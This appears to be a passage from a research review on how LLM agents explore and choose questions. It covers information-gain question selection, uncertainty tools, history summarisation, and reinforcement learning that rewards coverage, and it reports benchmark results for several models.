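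Leaving the choice to a separate rule works better. Choi and colleagues' method chooses peers with a UCB rule that gives a bonus to kinds of interaction it has rarely tried, and it improved results on their benchmarks. *BED-LLM* (2025) similarly uses a rule to choose questions. It lists hypotheses, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the rest. A question can have an unpredictable answer and still be uninformative. In a guessing game about animals, "Would it enjoy jazz?" might have an even chance of a yes for every animal, so the answer would reveal nothing about which animal it is. *BED-LLM* reports substantial improvements over earlier approaches, which suggests that the models already had useful knowledge but chose their questions badly. This weakness may be shrinking, at least in familiar games, since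 Filbry and colleagues' reasoning models roughly matched the program in 20 Questions.

Akke and colleagues gave their models a tool that reported the statistical method's predictions and uncertainties. The models' choices moved about halfway towards those of methods that seek out uncertain candidates. When they also removed the past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, the choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as Thompson sampling. This suggests that seeing earlier candidates draws a model towards similar ones. Although both changes increased exploration, neither reliably improved the experimental results.

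Removing the history does not always help either. In Li and colleagues' games, Kimi K3 did better with complete records of earlier attempts than with methods that summarised them, although Claude Opus 5 did best with one of the summarising methods. In a game with unknown rules, nobody can know in advance which details will matter. In one run, after Claude Opus 5 tried a combination of ingredients that failed, the summarising method produced a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

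Another explanation is that training seldom rewards exploration. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving small models further reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for completing tasks. Coverage in the task-free test fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Exploring less may have been the right policy for the training tasks, since an agent gains little by looking around a world whose layout and rules it can already guess. But the success rate of the model with task-only training fell sharply in a version of the household with moved objects and altered rules.

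Ye and colleagues then added one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, for every five task runs in training. Qwen3-4B's success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task-only training, and it rose to 79.5% when the model could explore before receiving its task. The task-only model gained nothing from the chance to explore first. Exploration training also reduced the share of repeated actions in failed runs from 63% to 25%, and success fell less in the altered household. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar change in the ordinary household world. Its trained agent visited more places in fewer steps than an agent trained with a different method, and more of its searches revealed something new.

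These experiments are good evidence that training can weaken or strengthen exploration, as it did for agents trained only with reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, because Ye and colleagues trained only models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 covered nearly 90% of the same worlds without this extra training.
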